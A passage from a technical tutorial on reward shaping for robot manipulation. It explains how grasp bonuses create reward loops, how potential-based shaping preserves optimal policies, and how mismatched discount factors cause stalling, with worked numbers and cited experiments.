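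Removing positive loops stops the robot from collecting bonuses repeatedly but does not guarantee policy invariance. For the undiscounted case, Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, requires the shaping reward to sum to exactly zero around every loop, and describes a generalization of that condition as necessary and sufficient for invariance.

### Testing the reward with a script

The graph describes the reward the designer intended, but the code may compute a different one. To test the code, the designer can hand-code a policy that grasps and releases the object, run it in the simulator and add up the reward it receives.

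*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends this sort of comparison. The designer chooses two trajectories, one clearly better than the other, and checks that the better one has the higher return. In seven of the nine published driving rewards the paper tested, a car that crashes halfway to its destination had a higher return than one that stays parked. To look for a loophole, the paper suggests taking a trajectory with the unwanted behavior and removing that behavior with as few other changes as possible. For a grasp bonus, this means running the same approach and grasp with and without the drops.

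Four short scripts cover most of the cases here:

- Grasp the block and take it straight to the target.
- Grasp it, then release and regrasp it until the episode ends.
- Grasp it, loop for as long as possible, then finish just before the time limit.
- Grasp it and hold it still.

All four should start from the same state and use the reward code from training, including any scaling or clipping. The calculation itself is short:

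```
state = env.reset(seed=0)
value, weight, done = 0, 1, False
while not done:
    action = script(state)
    state, reward, done = env.step(action)
    value += weight * reward
    weight *= gamma
```

In the running example, the first three scripts should return about 6.5, 9.2 and 9.5, and the fourth should return 1, counting from the first grasp. If the reward code also counts the steps before the first grasp, all the returns shrink by the same factor, apart from any reward for the approach, and their order stays the same. Setting gamma to 1 gives the undiscounted values.

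The script that holds still is a useful comparison even when the bonus is below break-even. With a bonus of 0.5, finishing is worth about 6.0 and an endless loop 5.2, so a fully trained policy should finish. But a robot that has only learned to grasp earns 0.5 and would earn much more by looping. Luo and colleagues found something similar with the drawers. Before training, successful attempts averaged a reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Training made both kinds of attempt more common. Their reward came from a learned model, so the result may not fully apply to a fixed bonus, but it is a reason to keep the bonus well below break-even, not just under it.

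Their own test before training scored between 120 and 512 attempts by the untrained policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and its predictions held in all nine of their studies. The test works only if the initial policy shows the fault at least occasionally. A policy that seldom grasps anything will hardly ever regrasp, but a script can perform the loop on purpose.

Tests of reward code find mistakes. Hu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *RoMA*, used an AI coding agent to write 5,000 simulated manipulation tasks, each with a function that decides whether the robot has succeeded. They tested each function on the starting state, on a solved state and usually on near misses, such as a half-completed swap of two objects. The agent revised 20.1% of the tasks after a test exposed a fault. These tests check individual outcomes, so they could catch a function that accepts an overturned block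 as a stacked one. They would miss a reward that detects grasps correctly but gives the same bonus twice, because only a script with at least two grasps can reveal that fault.

If the looping script earns more reward than a well-written finishing script, the reward needs changing. If it earns less, the result is less conclusive, because a trained policy may find a faster loop than the designer did. The designer should therefore also test variants that loosen and tighten the fingers slightly, or move a held block up and down across the lift threshold, and record how many steps each takes. The scripts should be rerun whenever the reward code changes. A script that placed and collected a furnace twice would have exposed the MineRL bug.

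## Replacing the bonus with a difference of potentials

Potential-based shaping rewards the robot when the potential Φ rises and charges it when the potential falls. On every step, the designer adds

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the task reward. This takes the profit out of dropping and regrasping. Unlike the penalties in the stage graph, it also leaves the best way of doing the task unchanged.

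### The grasp loop with a potential

Let Φ be 1 while the robot holds the block and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, there are four possible shaping rewards:

| Transition | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Free to held (grasp) | 0.99 × 1 − 0 | 0.99 |
| Held to held | 0.99 × 1 − 1 | −0.01 |
| Held to free (release) | 0.99 × 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Free to free | 0.99 × 0 − 0 | 0 |

With rewards discounted to the moment of the grasp, the ten-step loop adds 0.990 for the grasp and subtracts 0.039 for the four steps of lifting and 0.951 for the release. The sum is exactly zero, however many steps the robot holds the block.

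The small penalty for holding the block offsets the discounting of the release penalty. With a plain bonus of 1 for grasping and a penalty of 1 for releasing five steps later, the robot gained about 0.05 per loop. Here it loses 0.01 of that gain because the grasp earns only 0.99, and it loses the other 0.04 while holding the block.

The returns of the earlier plans change as follows, counting from the first grasp and assuming that the potential is 0 once the task is finished:

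| Plan | Entry bonus of 1 | Potential difference |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Loop until step 140, then finish | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| Loop for ever | 10.5 | 0 |
| Hold the block for ever | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows exactly the return each plan would get from the success reward alone. The robot also no longer gains by hovering, because the penalties for holding eventually cancel the reward for the grasp.

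A robot that drops the block by accident loses 1 and gets 0.99 for picking it up again, so it still has an immediate reason to regrasp. The potential also fixes the problem with the barrier, where penalizing every step back made the robot avoid a useful drop. Both routes start and end at the same potentials, so their shaping totals are equal, and the route that succeeds ten steps sooner keeps its full advantage of 0.52.

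### The invariance theorem

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this works for any task and any potential. If the designer adds F to the reward, every policy that is optimal for the shaped task is optimal for the original task, and every policy that is optimal for the original task is optimal for the shaped one. The theorem needs these conditions:

- Φ depends only on the state and stays the same throughout training.
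- The γ in the shaping reward is the learner's own discount factor.
- If γ is below 1 and the task goes on for ever, Φ has an upper and a lower limit.
- If γ is 1, every policy eventually reaches a final state that it cannot leave and where it earns nothing more. The potential of that state is 0.

Tasks that end also need a suitable final potential when γ is below 1, and 0 is the usual choice.

Klassen sets out the proof in a few lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return a robot can get if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. These action values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state, a′ the next action and E the average over possible next states:

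Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ·max Q*(s′, a′) ]

1. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides.
2. On the right, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again. The subtracted copy can go inside the maximum, because it is the same for every next action. This gives

   Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

3. The first three terms on the right are R + F, the shaped reward. The equation is therefore the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*.
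4. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards and potentials, a Bellman equation has only one bounded solution. The optimal action values of the shaped task must therefore be Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).
5. In any given state, Φ(s) is the same number for every action. Subtracting it lowers all the action values equally, so the best action stays the best.

The same subtraction applies to the value of any policy. A policy that falls 0.52 short of the best possible return in the original task also falls 0.52 short in the shaped one. This matters because training rarely finds an optimal policy.

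*Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of lecture notes, proves this version by working backwards from the last step of a task. The notes credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

### Why no other form is always safe

The second half of the theorem establishes necessity. If a shaping reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and no potential produces it, it will change the optimal policy in some task. Ng and colleagues add the qualification that the designer knows nothing further about the task.

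An entry bonus can change which method is best even if the robot collects it only once. Suppose a robot can push a block to its target in 60 steps or carry it there in 70. Pushing earns 5.47 after discounting and carrying earns 4.95. A bonus of 1 for grasping the block at step 5 raises the return from carrying to 5.90, which makes the slower method better. If a potential difference replaces the bonus, the shaping rewards total zero for both methods and pushing remains best.

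The original necessity proof allows for tasks in which any state can follow any other in a single step, so a block could jump from the table to its target. A roboticist can usually rule out such transitions, but Jenner and colleagues showed that this generally does not make other bonuses safe. Their proof assumes only that if two different states can follow the current one, different actions could lead to them. Under that condition, even when the designer knows which transitions are impossible, potential-based shaping is the only addition that is safe for every task reward and every set of probabilities for the remaining transitions.

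Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular task. If the gripper cannot release the block and the robot cannot finish without grasping it, a small grasp bonus may well leave the best policy unchanged. In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns against reading the necessity result as a ban on all other bonuses.

The review describes several wider classes of safe shaping. One of them, Generalized Reward Matching, subtracts every added reward before the episode ends, scaling up the amount to offset discounting. For a grasp bonus of 1, the subtraction 20 steps later would be 1.22. The necessity result does not apply to this method because the subtraction depends on earlier events as well as the current transition. Its inventors have tested it in small grid worlds, which are much simpler than robot manipulation.

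### Potentials for several stages

The stage graph in the previous section had potentials of 0 for a free block, 1 for a held one and 3 for a lifted one. Used directly as Φ, they give these shaping rewards, shown beside the design that penalized every step back:

| Transition | Penalty for every step back | Potential difference |
|---|---|---|
| Free to held | 1 | 0.99 |
| Held to lifted | 2 | 1.97 |
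| Lifted to held | −2 | −2.01 |
| Held to free | −1 | −1 |
| Lifted to free | −4 | −3 |
| Staying held | 0 | −0.01 |
| Staying lifted | 0 | −0.03 |

The two designs differ most when the robot drops the object from the lifted stage. The penalty design subtracts 4, although the robot gained only 3 in reaching that stage. The potential-based design subtracts 3.

These stages provide no guidance between grasping the block and reaching the height at which it counts as lifted. A height term fills the gap. For a lift of 10 cm, the designer can set

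Φ = 1 + 2h/10

while the robot holds the block at height h in centimetres, and 0 while it does not. The potential rises smoothly from 1 at the table to 3 at the full height.

Raising the block from 5 to 6 cm then gives a reward of 0.178, and lowering it again gives −0.22. After discounting, the two rewards sum to about −0.04, the same total as holding the block still at 5 cm for two steps. The robot therefore gains nothing by moving the block up and down.

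It is sensible to cap the potential at its value at the target height. The optimal policy would be the same without the cap, but the robot might spend a lot of time early in training lifting the block too high. Counting height only while the block is in the gripper similarly avoids encouraging the robot to knock the block upwards.

The code must also use the same potential for a state when the robot arrives there and when it leaves. If a noisy sensor reports a height of 6.0 cm at the end of one step and 5.8 cm at the start of the next, although nothing has moved, the potentials no longer cancel. Saving Φ(next state) and reusing it as the following step's Φ(current state) prevents this.

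### Choosing the stage values

The theorem allows any stage values, but the robot learns faster with some than with others. A good value for each stage is the reward a competent robot could still expect from there. If Φ were exactly the optimal value, the best achievable shaped return would be zero from every state. On a predictable route to success, each correct step would earn zero and each mistake would immediately earn a negative reward.

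The 1999 paper illustrates the method with a grid in which a learner must collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal, at a cost of 1 per step. According to Klassen, one of the potentials in the experiment was

Φ = −t·(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The formula divides the journey into five equal parts, one for each flag and one for the goal, and assumes that the learner is halfway through its current part. If t is 40, the potential is −36 at the start and rises by 8 with each flag. The state has to include the number of flags collected, since otherwise two situations with different potentials would look identical.

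In a simpler grid without flags, each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. The potential was minus the number of moves to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves. Both estimates are rough, but neither requires solving the task first.

The same method works for the grasping robot. A state from which success is certain in m steps is worth 10γ^(m−1), because the learner does not discount the reward on the next step. A robot that has just grasped the block is 60 steps from success, so its state is worth 5.53. If a robot beside a free block is 65 steps from success and one that has finished lifting is 56 steps away, their states are worth 5.26 and 5.75.

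These values are close together because they don't include the chance that the robot fails. If a good policy succeeds from 70% of free states, 80% of held ones and 90% of lifted ones, multiplying by those chances gives 3.68, 4.42 and 5.18. The values are now further apart because success is more likely at each later stage.

The designer could also subtract 3.68 from all three values, leaving the potential of the finished task at 0. This would make the penalty for staying in each stage smaller without changing the optimal policy. The shift can still affect how well a neural network learns. Bahrpeyma cites experiments from 2025 in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning.

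### The potential as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why shaping rewards help even though they cancel over a whole attempt. It covers Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state and corrects an entry after each step.

Wiewiora compares two such learners. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward, but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s), so that its estimates are higher in promising states. After each step, a learner moves its estimate by a fraction of the error

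reward + γ × (best estimate in the next state) − (current estimate)

The learner with shaping receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). In the learner without shaping, the best estimate in the next state is higher by Φ(s′) and the current estimate is higher by Φ(s). After discounting, this adds the same γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the error. If both learners have the same experiences, they therefore make the same correction at every step, and their tables always differ by Φ(s).

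The learners also behave alike if their choice of action depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state. The usual rules meet this condition, such as taking the action with the highest estimate, with or without occasional random actions. Wiewiora says the result extends to several related learning methods.

A grasp potential of 1 therefore works like an initial estimate that holding the block is worth 1 more than not holding it. The robot tends to return to grasping and try actions from there. If those attempts fail, its estimates fall and it explores other states. An entry bonus, by contrast, has a lasting effect because the robot keeps receiving reward for each grasp, however much it learns.

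The equivalence also means that a potential cannot repair a faulty task reward, because the learner still ends up maximizing that reward. If the success test for stacking accepts an overturned block, as in the Lego task, flipping the block remains the best policy under any potential. A potential could make the learner find this trick earlier or later.

A poor potential can make learning very slow. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the learner has to find a goal, in which the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are below the true values. The time grows only polynomially if the estimates are too high and actions have predictable results. A potential that makes an unhelpful stage look attractive may therefore add a lot of training time, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy.

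The proof covers only learners that store their estimates in a table. Robots that learn from cameras use neural networks, and Bahrpeyma advises against assuming that the equivalence carries over to them. Correcting a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. Starting a network at a chosen Φ is also harder than filling in a table, so adding the shaping reward may be the more practical way to supply the guess.

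### The shaping reward as a gradient

A hiker who walks from a valley to a hut gains the same height by any path, and a walk that returns to its starting point has no net climb. In physics, a force is called conservative if the work it does likewise depends only on the start and end points. Such a force is the gradient of a potential, so the potential's rate of change in each direction determines the force in that direction.

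Jenner and colleagues built a version of this mathematics for reinforcement learning. States are points, transitions are connections between them, and the gradient of Φ along a transition is γΦ(next) − Φ(current), which is the shaping reward. They call a reward function conservative if all infinite paths from the same state have the same discounted total reward. They prove that a reward function is conservative exactly when it is the gradient of a bounded potential.

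The potential should be bounded because the total shaping reward over T steps includes a final term, γ^T·Φ(end). If the potential could grow as fast as γ^T shrinks, this term would never fade and could favour some policies over others. This problem rarely arises in grasping, where the robot's workspace limits the height of a block and so bounds any potential based on it.

Vector calculus also has a local test for conservative forces, the curl. The equivalent for rewards compares two routes of two steps each with the same start and end. For the grasp bonus, one such route is to hold the block for two steps, and another is to release it and immediately grasp it again, as a flickering contact signal might report:

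| Two-step route | Entry bonus | Potential difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold | 0 | −0.0199 |
| Release, regrasp | 0.99 | −0.0199 |

The potential passes the test, but the entry bonus does not. A designer can run this comparison on the reward code itself, using pairs of motions such as "raise, then move left" and "move left, then raise".

A reward that fails the test is not conservative, but one that passes is certain to be conservative only if any two transitions from the same state can reach a common state one step later. A real arm is unlikely to meet this condition because recovering from a drop takes several steps, so the designer should also check longer loops.

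The same mathematics can show whether two reward functions differ only by a potential. Jenner and colleagues prove that each family of such equivalent rewards has exactly one member in which the weighted reward leaving each state balances the discounted reward entering it. Converting two reward tables to that form would show whether they are equivalent, even if their grasp and lift terms look very different.

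### Changing the potential during training

Designers often want to adjust a potential as they learn more about the task, or have a program learn it during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that policy invariance survives such changes if the shaping reward uses the potential in force at each end of the step:

F = γΦ(next state, at arrival) − Φ(current state, at departure)

The sums then cancel as before. According to Bahrpeyma, the potentials must also stay within fixed limits, or, in a task that ends, the last one must not depend on the robot's earlier actions.

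Suppose the potential for holding a block falls from 2 to 1 while the robot has it in its gripper. The robot received 1.98 for the grasp. Under the correct formula, its reward is 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01 when the potential changes, and it loses another 1 when it lets go. If the code uses the new potential at both ends of the step, the robot loses only 0.01 at the change and, after letting go, keeps almost 1 of its reward for the grasp. With this error, a potential that fell during each hold and recovered before the next grasp would create a new reward cycle.

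Many learning programs store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards when Φ changes. If the program recalculates both potentials with the latest Φ, each stored reward has the correct form for a fixed potential, and the learner solves a series of slightly different tasks with the same optimal policies. If it updates only the potential at arrival and keeps the old one at departure, the terms don't cancel, and the optimal policies are no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

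If the potential follows a schedule, the state has to include the time for the guarantee to apply. If the potential depends on the learner's own estimates or memory, the state would have to include those too, and a result about that enlarged task does not automatically apply to the original one. In all these cases, the theorem concerns the best policy, not how quickly it is learned. Frequent changes to the potential also change a neural network's training targets, which may slow learning.

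### Evidence from robot manipulation

Three studies use potential differences to train robot arms, but none compares this method with an entry bonus in a task where the robot could gain extra reward by dropping and regrasping the object. The studies are therefore better evidence on whether the method works with cameras and neural networks than on how well it stops cycling.

*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2021) trained a simulated arm to pick up and place blocks using overhead images. Detectors determined facts such as whether the gripper held a block, and each combination of facts was a stage. The potential was γ^d, where d is the smallest number of stage changes to the goal, and the reward for each move was γ times the new potential minus the old one. In the two-block stacking task, γ was 0.7, so the potential was 0.49 with both blocks on the table, 0.7 with one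 in the gripper and 1 at the goal. Correct moves earned zero. A move that left both blocks on the table earned −0.147, and putting a held block back on the table would earn −0.357.

The potential at the goal was 1 instead of 0, and the shaping reward replaced the success reward rather than only adding guidance to it. An episode that ends at the goal after T steps then has a total reward of γ^T minus a constant, which is highest when the robot finishes soonest.

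The correct shaping formula alone was not enough for the network to learn a good policy, even for stacking one red block on another. When both blocks were on the table, the true values were 0 for picking one up and −0.147 for trying to place one. The network's estimates were nearly the same, at −0.073 and −0.090. When the network was also given the current stage, its estimates were −0.021 and −0.152, and it learned the task much better. The reward was the same in both cases, so the difficulty was in recognizing the stage from an image.

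In *Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field*, Zhong and Lee (2026) trained an arm to push and turn objects until it could grasp them. Their potential rises as the object gets closer to any of ten poses in which a grasp should work. In simulation, a policy with full information about the object's shape succeeded with 84.0% of the objects from training and 77.9% of new ones. A policy that aimed for a specific pose reached 52.0% and 50.2%, even when it could always choose the nearest of the ten. On a real robot, the complete method grasped the object in 31 of 50 attempts (62%) from difficult positions, where a direct grasp worked 8% of the time.

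The reward formula in this study has the exact discounted form, but it contains only the potential difference, which limits what the theorem guarantees. In an endless task, this reward alone would give every policy the same return, so the preference for graspable poses has to come from some other reward or from the potential at the end of an attempt.

The potential also depends on which of the ten poses the program selected earlier. The same object position can have different potentials, so the theorem applies only if the state includes that earlier choice. Removing this dependence lowered success with the training objects from 84.0% to 78.1%, so it seems worth keeping. The comparison with the pose-seeking policy mainly tests the choice of target, and doesn't show how much using a difference of potentials contributed.

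Müller and Kudenko (2026) provide the most useful comparison in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They showed pairs of images to a vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about pictures, and asked which was closer to the goal. A second network learned a score from the answers. One method used this score as a potential, and another used it directly as an added reward. Both had the same success reward. The simulated tasks included pressing a button and opening a window or a microwave, with five training runs per method.

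Learning was faster in every task with the potential method than with the success reward alone. The direct reward helped about as much with the window and the microwave, but it interfered with learning to press the button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch. The theory would predict this for an unreliable score. The model picked the correct image in only 59.4% of the button comparisons, where always choosing the same side would score 49.5%. With the drawer and one of the doors, the model did no better than always choosing the same side, but the potential method still improved slightly on the success reward alone.

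To test bad advice more thoroughly, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model's answers with correct ones and reversed a chosen share of them. They did 20 training runs of a door-opening task at each setting. When most answers were wrong, the robot did worse at first than with no shaping. But it eventually learned the task even when every answer was wrong, and it learned clearly faster than without shaping once at least 60% were right. This pattern fits Wiewiora's account well, because a bad first guess wastes time but experience can correct it.

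Müller and Kudenko use the exact discounted form and set the potential of final states to 0. They keep every other potential below 0.9, so that a step into a final goal state with a reward of 1 still earns a positive reward after the previous state's potential is subtracted. Whenever the potential changes, they recalculate the rewards in the replay buffer with the new one. They cite the 2012 theorem on changing potentials, but this procedure is closer to solving a series of tasks with fixed potentials.

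## Using the same discount factor in the reward and the learner

A common shortcut is to reward the robot with Φ(next) − Φ(current) instead of γΦ(next) − Φ(current), and then train it with a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.99 the two formulas look almost the same, but the shortcut gives the robot a lasting gain for just holding an object.

### What the shortcut adds

The shortcut splits into two parts:

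Φ(next) − Φ(current) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next)

The part in brackets is exact shaping, which does not change the optimal policies. The other part adds a reward at every step, proportional to the potential of the state the robot arrives in. If Φ is 1 while the robot holds the block and 0 otherwise, the robot gets an extra 0.01 for each step of holding.

In an endless task, exact shaping adds the same total to every policy's return, so only the shortcut's extra reward can change which policy is best. The shortcut therefore has the same effect as a per-step stage reward of 0.01, including the incentive to hover.

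Dropping and regrasping also earns something, though less. The robot gains b at each grasp and loses b when it lets go m steps later. If the whole loop takes k steps, repeating it for ever is worth

b(1 − γ^m) / (1 − γ^k)

The robot holds the block for only part of the loop, so m is smaller than k and the loop is always worth less than b. Holding the block forever is worth exactly b, because the robot never loses the bonus. In the running example, the robot lets go 5 steps into a loop of 10, which makes the endless loop worth about 0.51.

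These are the returns for the usual plans, counting from the first grasp and with a potential of 0 once the task is finished:

| Plan | Exact shaping | Shortcut without γ |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Loop until step 140, then finish | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Hold the block for ever | 0 | 1 |
| Loop for ever | 0 | 0.51 |

The shortcut removes most of the gain from regrasping, which was 10.5 with an entry bonus, and finishing at once is still by far the best plan. But a robot that has learned to grasp but not yet to finish now earns more by holding the block than by trying anything that might make it drop the block.

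### When stalling pays

Under the shortcut, a robot that already holds the block earns nothing for continuing to hold it. If it finishes, it earns the success reward and loses the potential of the held block. A robot that is certain to succeed should therefore stall only if that potential is larger than the success reward. With a potential of 12 for holding and a success reward of 10, the last step would earn −2, and the best policy would never take it. Exact shaping avoids this, whatever the size of the potential, because it also gives the robot a negative reward for each step it spends holding the block.

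Stalling is more likely when finishing is risky. Suppose a robot has a peg just above a hole, at a potential of 0.9. Inserting it would raise the potential to 1, and a failed attempt would knock the peg away and lower the potential to 0.2. Assume that both outcomes take equally long, that the potential then stays at its new value, and that the robot cannot recover from a failure. With the shortcut as its only reward, the robot would gain 0.1 or lose 0.7, so an attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 87.5% of the time. A success reward of 1 lowers the threshold to 39%. With exact shaping and the same success reward, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile, because holding the peg above the hole brings no reward in the original task.

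### The Robo-Dopamine experiment

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, report the clearest evidence of stalling on real robots. They trained a model to estimate from several camera views how far a task has progressed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used the estimate as the potential. They also worked out what happens if the reward is simply the change in progress. Over an endless task, the return is

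−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

where s₀ is the starting state and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the states that follow. The first term is the same for every policy. The rest grows with the time spent at high progress, so Tan and colleagues conclude that the robot should get to a high-progress state quickly and stay there.

Their derivation includes no success reward and doesn't quite prove that the robot will stop short of the goal. Progress is highest when the task is finished, so a robot that could finish reliably and keep that potential afterwards would still do best by finishing. Stalling needs a further cause, such as the risk of losing progress or a potential that falls to 0 when the task ends.

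The experiment suggests that such causes are common in practice. On three real-world tasks, the full system succeeded 85.0% of the time. Without exact shaping, it succeeded 41.3% of the time, and the robots stagnated in "good-enough" states. Tan and colleagues also tested three simpler ways of estimating progress and a version that did not adapt the progress model to each new task. Each of these variants succeeded at least 62.5% of the time.

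The comparison shows that the form of the reward can matter a great deal even when the progress estimates come from the same model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the missing γ. The paper doesn't name the three tasks or write out the reward that replaced exact shaping, so the replacement may also have lacked the success reward of 1. In that case, the drop of 43.7 percentage points would reflect both changes. The experiment also didn't count regrasps, so it is evidence about stalling, not reward cycles.

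The wrong shaping may be worse than none. Across all eight of the paper's real-world tasks, a learner with only a success reward reached 68.0%, well above the 41.3%. This is only a rough comparison because the sets of tasks differ.

Exact shaping also can't correct the progress model's mistakes about success. The system gave the success reward whenever estimated progress reached 0.95, so a robot could still earn it when the task only looked finished.

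### A recent progress reward

The shortcut is still in use. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair, then replayed the learned motions on a real robot with a 15 kg mannequin. They first rewarded precise placement at every time step, so the simulated robot hurried to the wheelchair to collect the reward for longer and placed the person less precisely.

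They replaced it with the change in a precision score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. As they point out, these changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, whatever path the robot takes. That holds for an undiscounted sum, but their learner discounts rewards with γ = 0.99. The shorter episodes last 300 steps (10 seconds at 30 decisions per second), so an improvement at the end of one counts about 5% as much as the same improvement at the start.

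A robot can therefore still earn more by being fast than by being precise. Starting from a score of 0, a robot that reaches 0.8 after 100 steps and stays there earns 0.29 after discounting, while one that reaches 0.9 after 150 steps earns 0.20. But the incentive to rush is roughly a hundred times smaller than before, so the bonus for completing the task has much more influence. Miller and colleagues give no figures for the effect of this change.

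The leftover reward probably does little harm in their task. The precision score is highest when the person is correctly seated, so a robot that keeps it high does what the designers want. A grasp potential is different because it rewards a stage that the robot has to leave.

### Keeping the two factors equal

If the reward code uses a discount factor g and the learner uses γ, the reward contains an extra (g − γ)Φ(next) at every step. Leaving out γ is the special case of this error where g = 1.

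The two discount factors are often set in separate files, so it is easy to change only one. If a designer lowers the learner's factor from 0.99 to 0.95 but leaves the reward code at 0.99, the robot earns an extra 0.04 for each step it holds the block, four times as much as with the original shortcut. Raising the learner's factor to 0.995 instead makes grasping the block and holding it forever worth −1, so a robot that has not yet learned to finish does better by never picking the block up.

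The script that grasps the block and holds it still can expose this mistake. If it holds for 200 steps after the grasp, the discounted shaping reward should total about 0.13 with exact shaping at γ = 0.99, but the shortcut gives 1. The 0.13 is the discounted potential at the end of the script, so it shrinks towards 0 if the script runs longer.

The discount factor also depends on how often the robot makes a decision. Tan and colleagues write it as γ = e^(−λh), where h is the length of a time step and λ is the rate per second at which rewards lose value. If a robot switches from 10 decisions per second to 30, the designer has to raise γ from 0.99 to about 0.9967 in both the reward and the learner to keep the same discount rate per second.

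Some policies choose several actions at once. In one of their simulations, Tan and colleagues used a policy that outputs eight at a time. If a learner discounts once per group of eight, the shaping reward should use the potentials at the start and end of the group, with one factor of γ. Summing eight single-step shaping rewards would give a robot that holds the block a penalty of 0.08 per group instead of 0.01.

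Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately used different discount factors in *World Potential Model*. They trained language-model agents on simulated household and science tasks, with potentials based on the milestones an agent had reached. Their reward uses γ, but their learner discounts by γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. This leaves an extra γ(1 − ρ)Φ(next) per step, which favours agents that make progress early and keep it. They acknowledge that the design gives up policy invariance.

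In all six comparisons, agents trained with the mismatched reward succeeded more often than agents trained only on final outcomes, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The outcome-only agents had no potential, so the results show that a mismatched reward can be useful, but not whether it is better than an exact one.

### Negative potentials and the cost of delay

With negative potentials, the extra term (1 − γ)Φ(next) is a charge. The shortcut then penalizes delay.

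Nouri and colleagues used such a reward to extend their cube task to stacking. After the robot had lifted the first cube, a separately trained skill called Place moved it over a second cube and let go. The potential is

Φ = −(horizontal distance + height error) / 5 cm

The horizontal distance is measured between the centres of the two cubes. The height error is measured from a moving target. This target stays 5 cm above the final height while the cubes are at least 2.5 cm apart horizontally, and comes down as they line up. At each step, the robot earns Φ(next) − Φ(current) and loses 0.01. It earns 10 when the stack is complete. The shaping reward stops once the robot begins to release the cube, which happens only near the target, where the potential is between −0.75 and 0.

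A cube that is 10 cm to the side of its target and at the right height for that distance has a potential of −2. The learner uses γ = 0.99, so relative to exact shaping the robot loses an extra 0.02 for each step it waits there, twice the explicit time penalty. Starting the same movement ten steps later reduces the shaping reward by 0.19, adds 0.10 in time penalties and delays the success reward.

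The sign of the potential matters because a finished task has a potential of 0. Finishing ends a series of small rewards if every earlier state has a positive potential, or a series of small penalties if every earlier state has a negative one. In a task that never ends, the sign makes no difference, because adding 10 to every potential leaves Φ(next) − Φ(current) unchanged. The robot prefers states of higher potential either way.

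The Place skill succeeded in 322 of the 385 attempts that reached it, or 83.6%. Of its 63 failures, 46 were timeouts, so the penalty for delay didn't always make the robot fast enough. Nouri and colleagues did not train a version with exact shaping, so it is unclear whether omitting γ helped.

### Small rewards for standing still

Exact shaping appears to have the opposite fault, because it can give the robot a positive reward for doing nothing. If Nouri and colleagues had included γ, a robot that left the cube at a potential of −2 would have received 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02 at every step.

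As with the coffee-fetching agent, any reward for waiting is offset by an equal reduction in the discounted reward for moving later. A robot that waits ten steps and then moves directly to a state with potential 0 receives 0.19 while waiting and 1.81, after discounting, for the move. The total is 2, the same as for moving at once. The success reward still favours finishing early.

Even so, the small rewards can have the wrong sign for small movements. At a potential of −2, the robot still earns a positive reward if it moves the cube away from the target by less than about 1 mm per step. Positive potentials can instead penalize slow progress. With the earlier height potential, Φ = 1 + 2h/10, a robot holding the block at 5 cm receives a small penalty if it raises the block by less than about 1 mm per step.

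Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that any continuously varying potential has one of these faults. When the potential is positive, a rise smaller than (1 − γ)Φ/γ earns a negative shaping reward, so the rise needed for a positive reward grows with the potential. Müller and Kudenko use a potential that grows exponentially with progress, which makes the smallest advance that earns a positive reward the same throughout the task. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.99, the robot earns a positive shaping reward whenever it advances by more than about 0.3% of the task in one step.

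Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, check for this problem when choosing the potential. Their system writes candidate potentials as short programs and scores them on five demonstrations of the task. One part of the score is the share of steps in a successful demonstration where γΦ(next) − Φ(current) is at least zero. The other parts favor potentials that identify the current stage and rise steadily over time.

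After 20 minutes of training with the chosen reward, a real robot arm succeeded in all 20 attempts at opening a box and all 20 at inserting a peg. Training with only a success reward produced no successes at either task. After an hour, the robot could also unscrew a light bulb and put it on the table in 9 of 20 attempts. The design includes a second potential for milestones, and Xu and colleagues did not test the positive-reward criterion alone, but the results show that exact discounting with positive potentials can work on hardware.

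### Shifting the potential by a constant

The small rewards matter most at the start of training, before the learner has corrected its initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko consider a Q-learner that starts with the same estimate Q₀ for every action. Its first update raises an action's estimate only if the reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. The reward for a step in the right direction can be below this threshold if Q₀ is high or every step carries a penalty. The learner will then avoid repeating the step, at least for a while.

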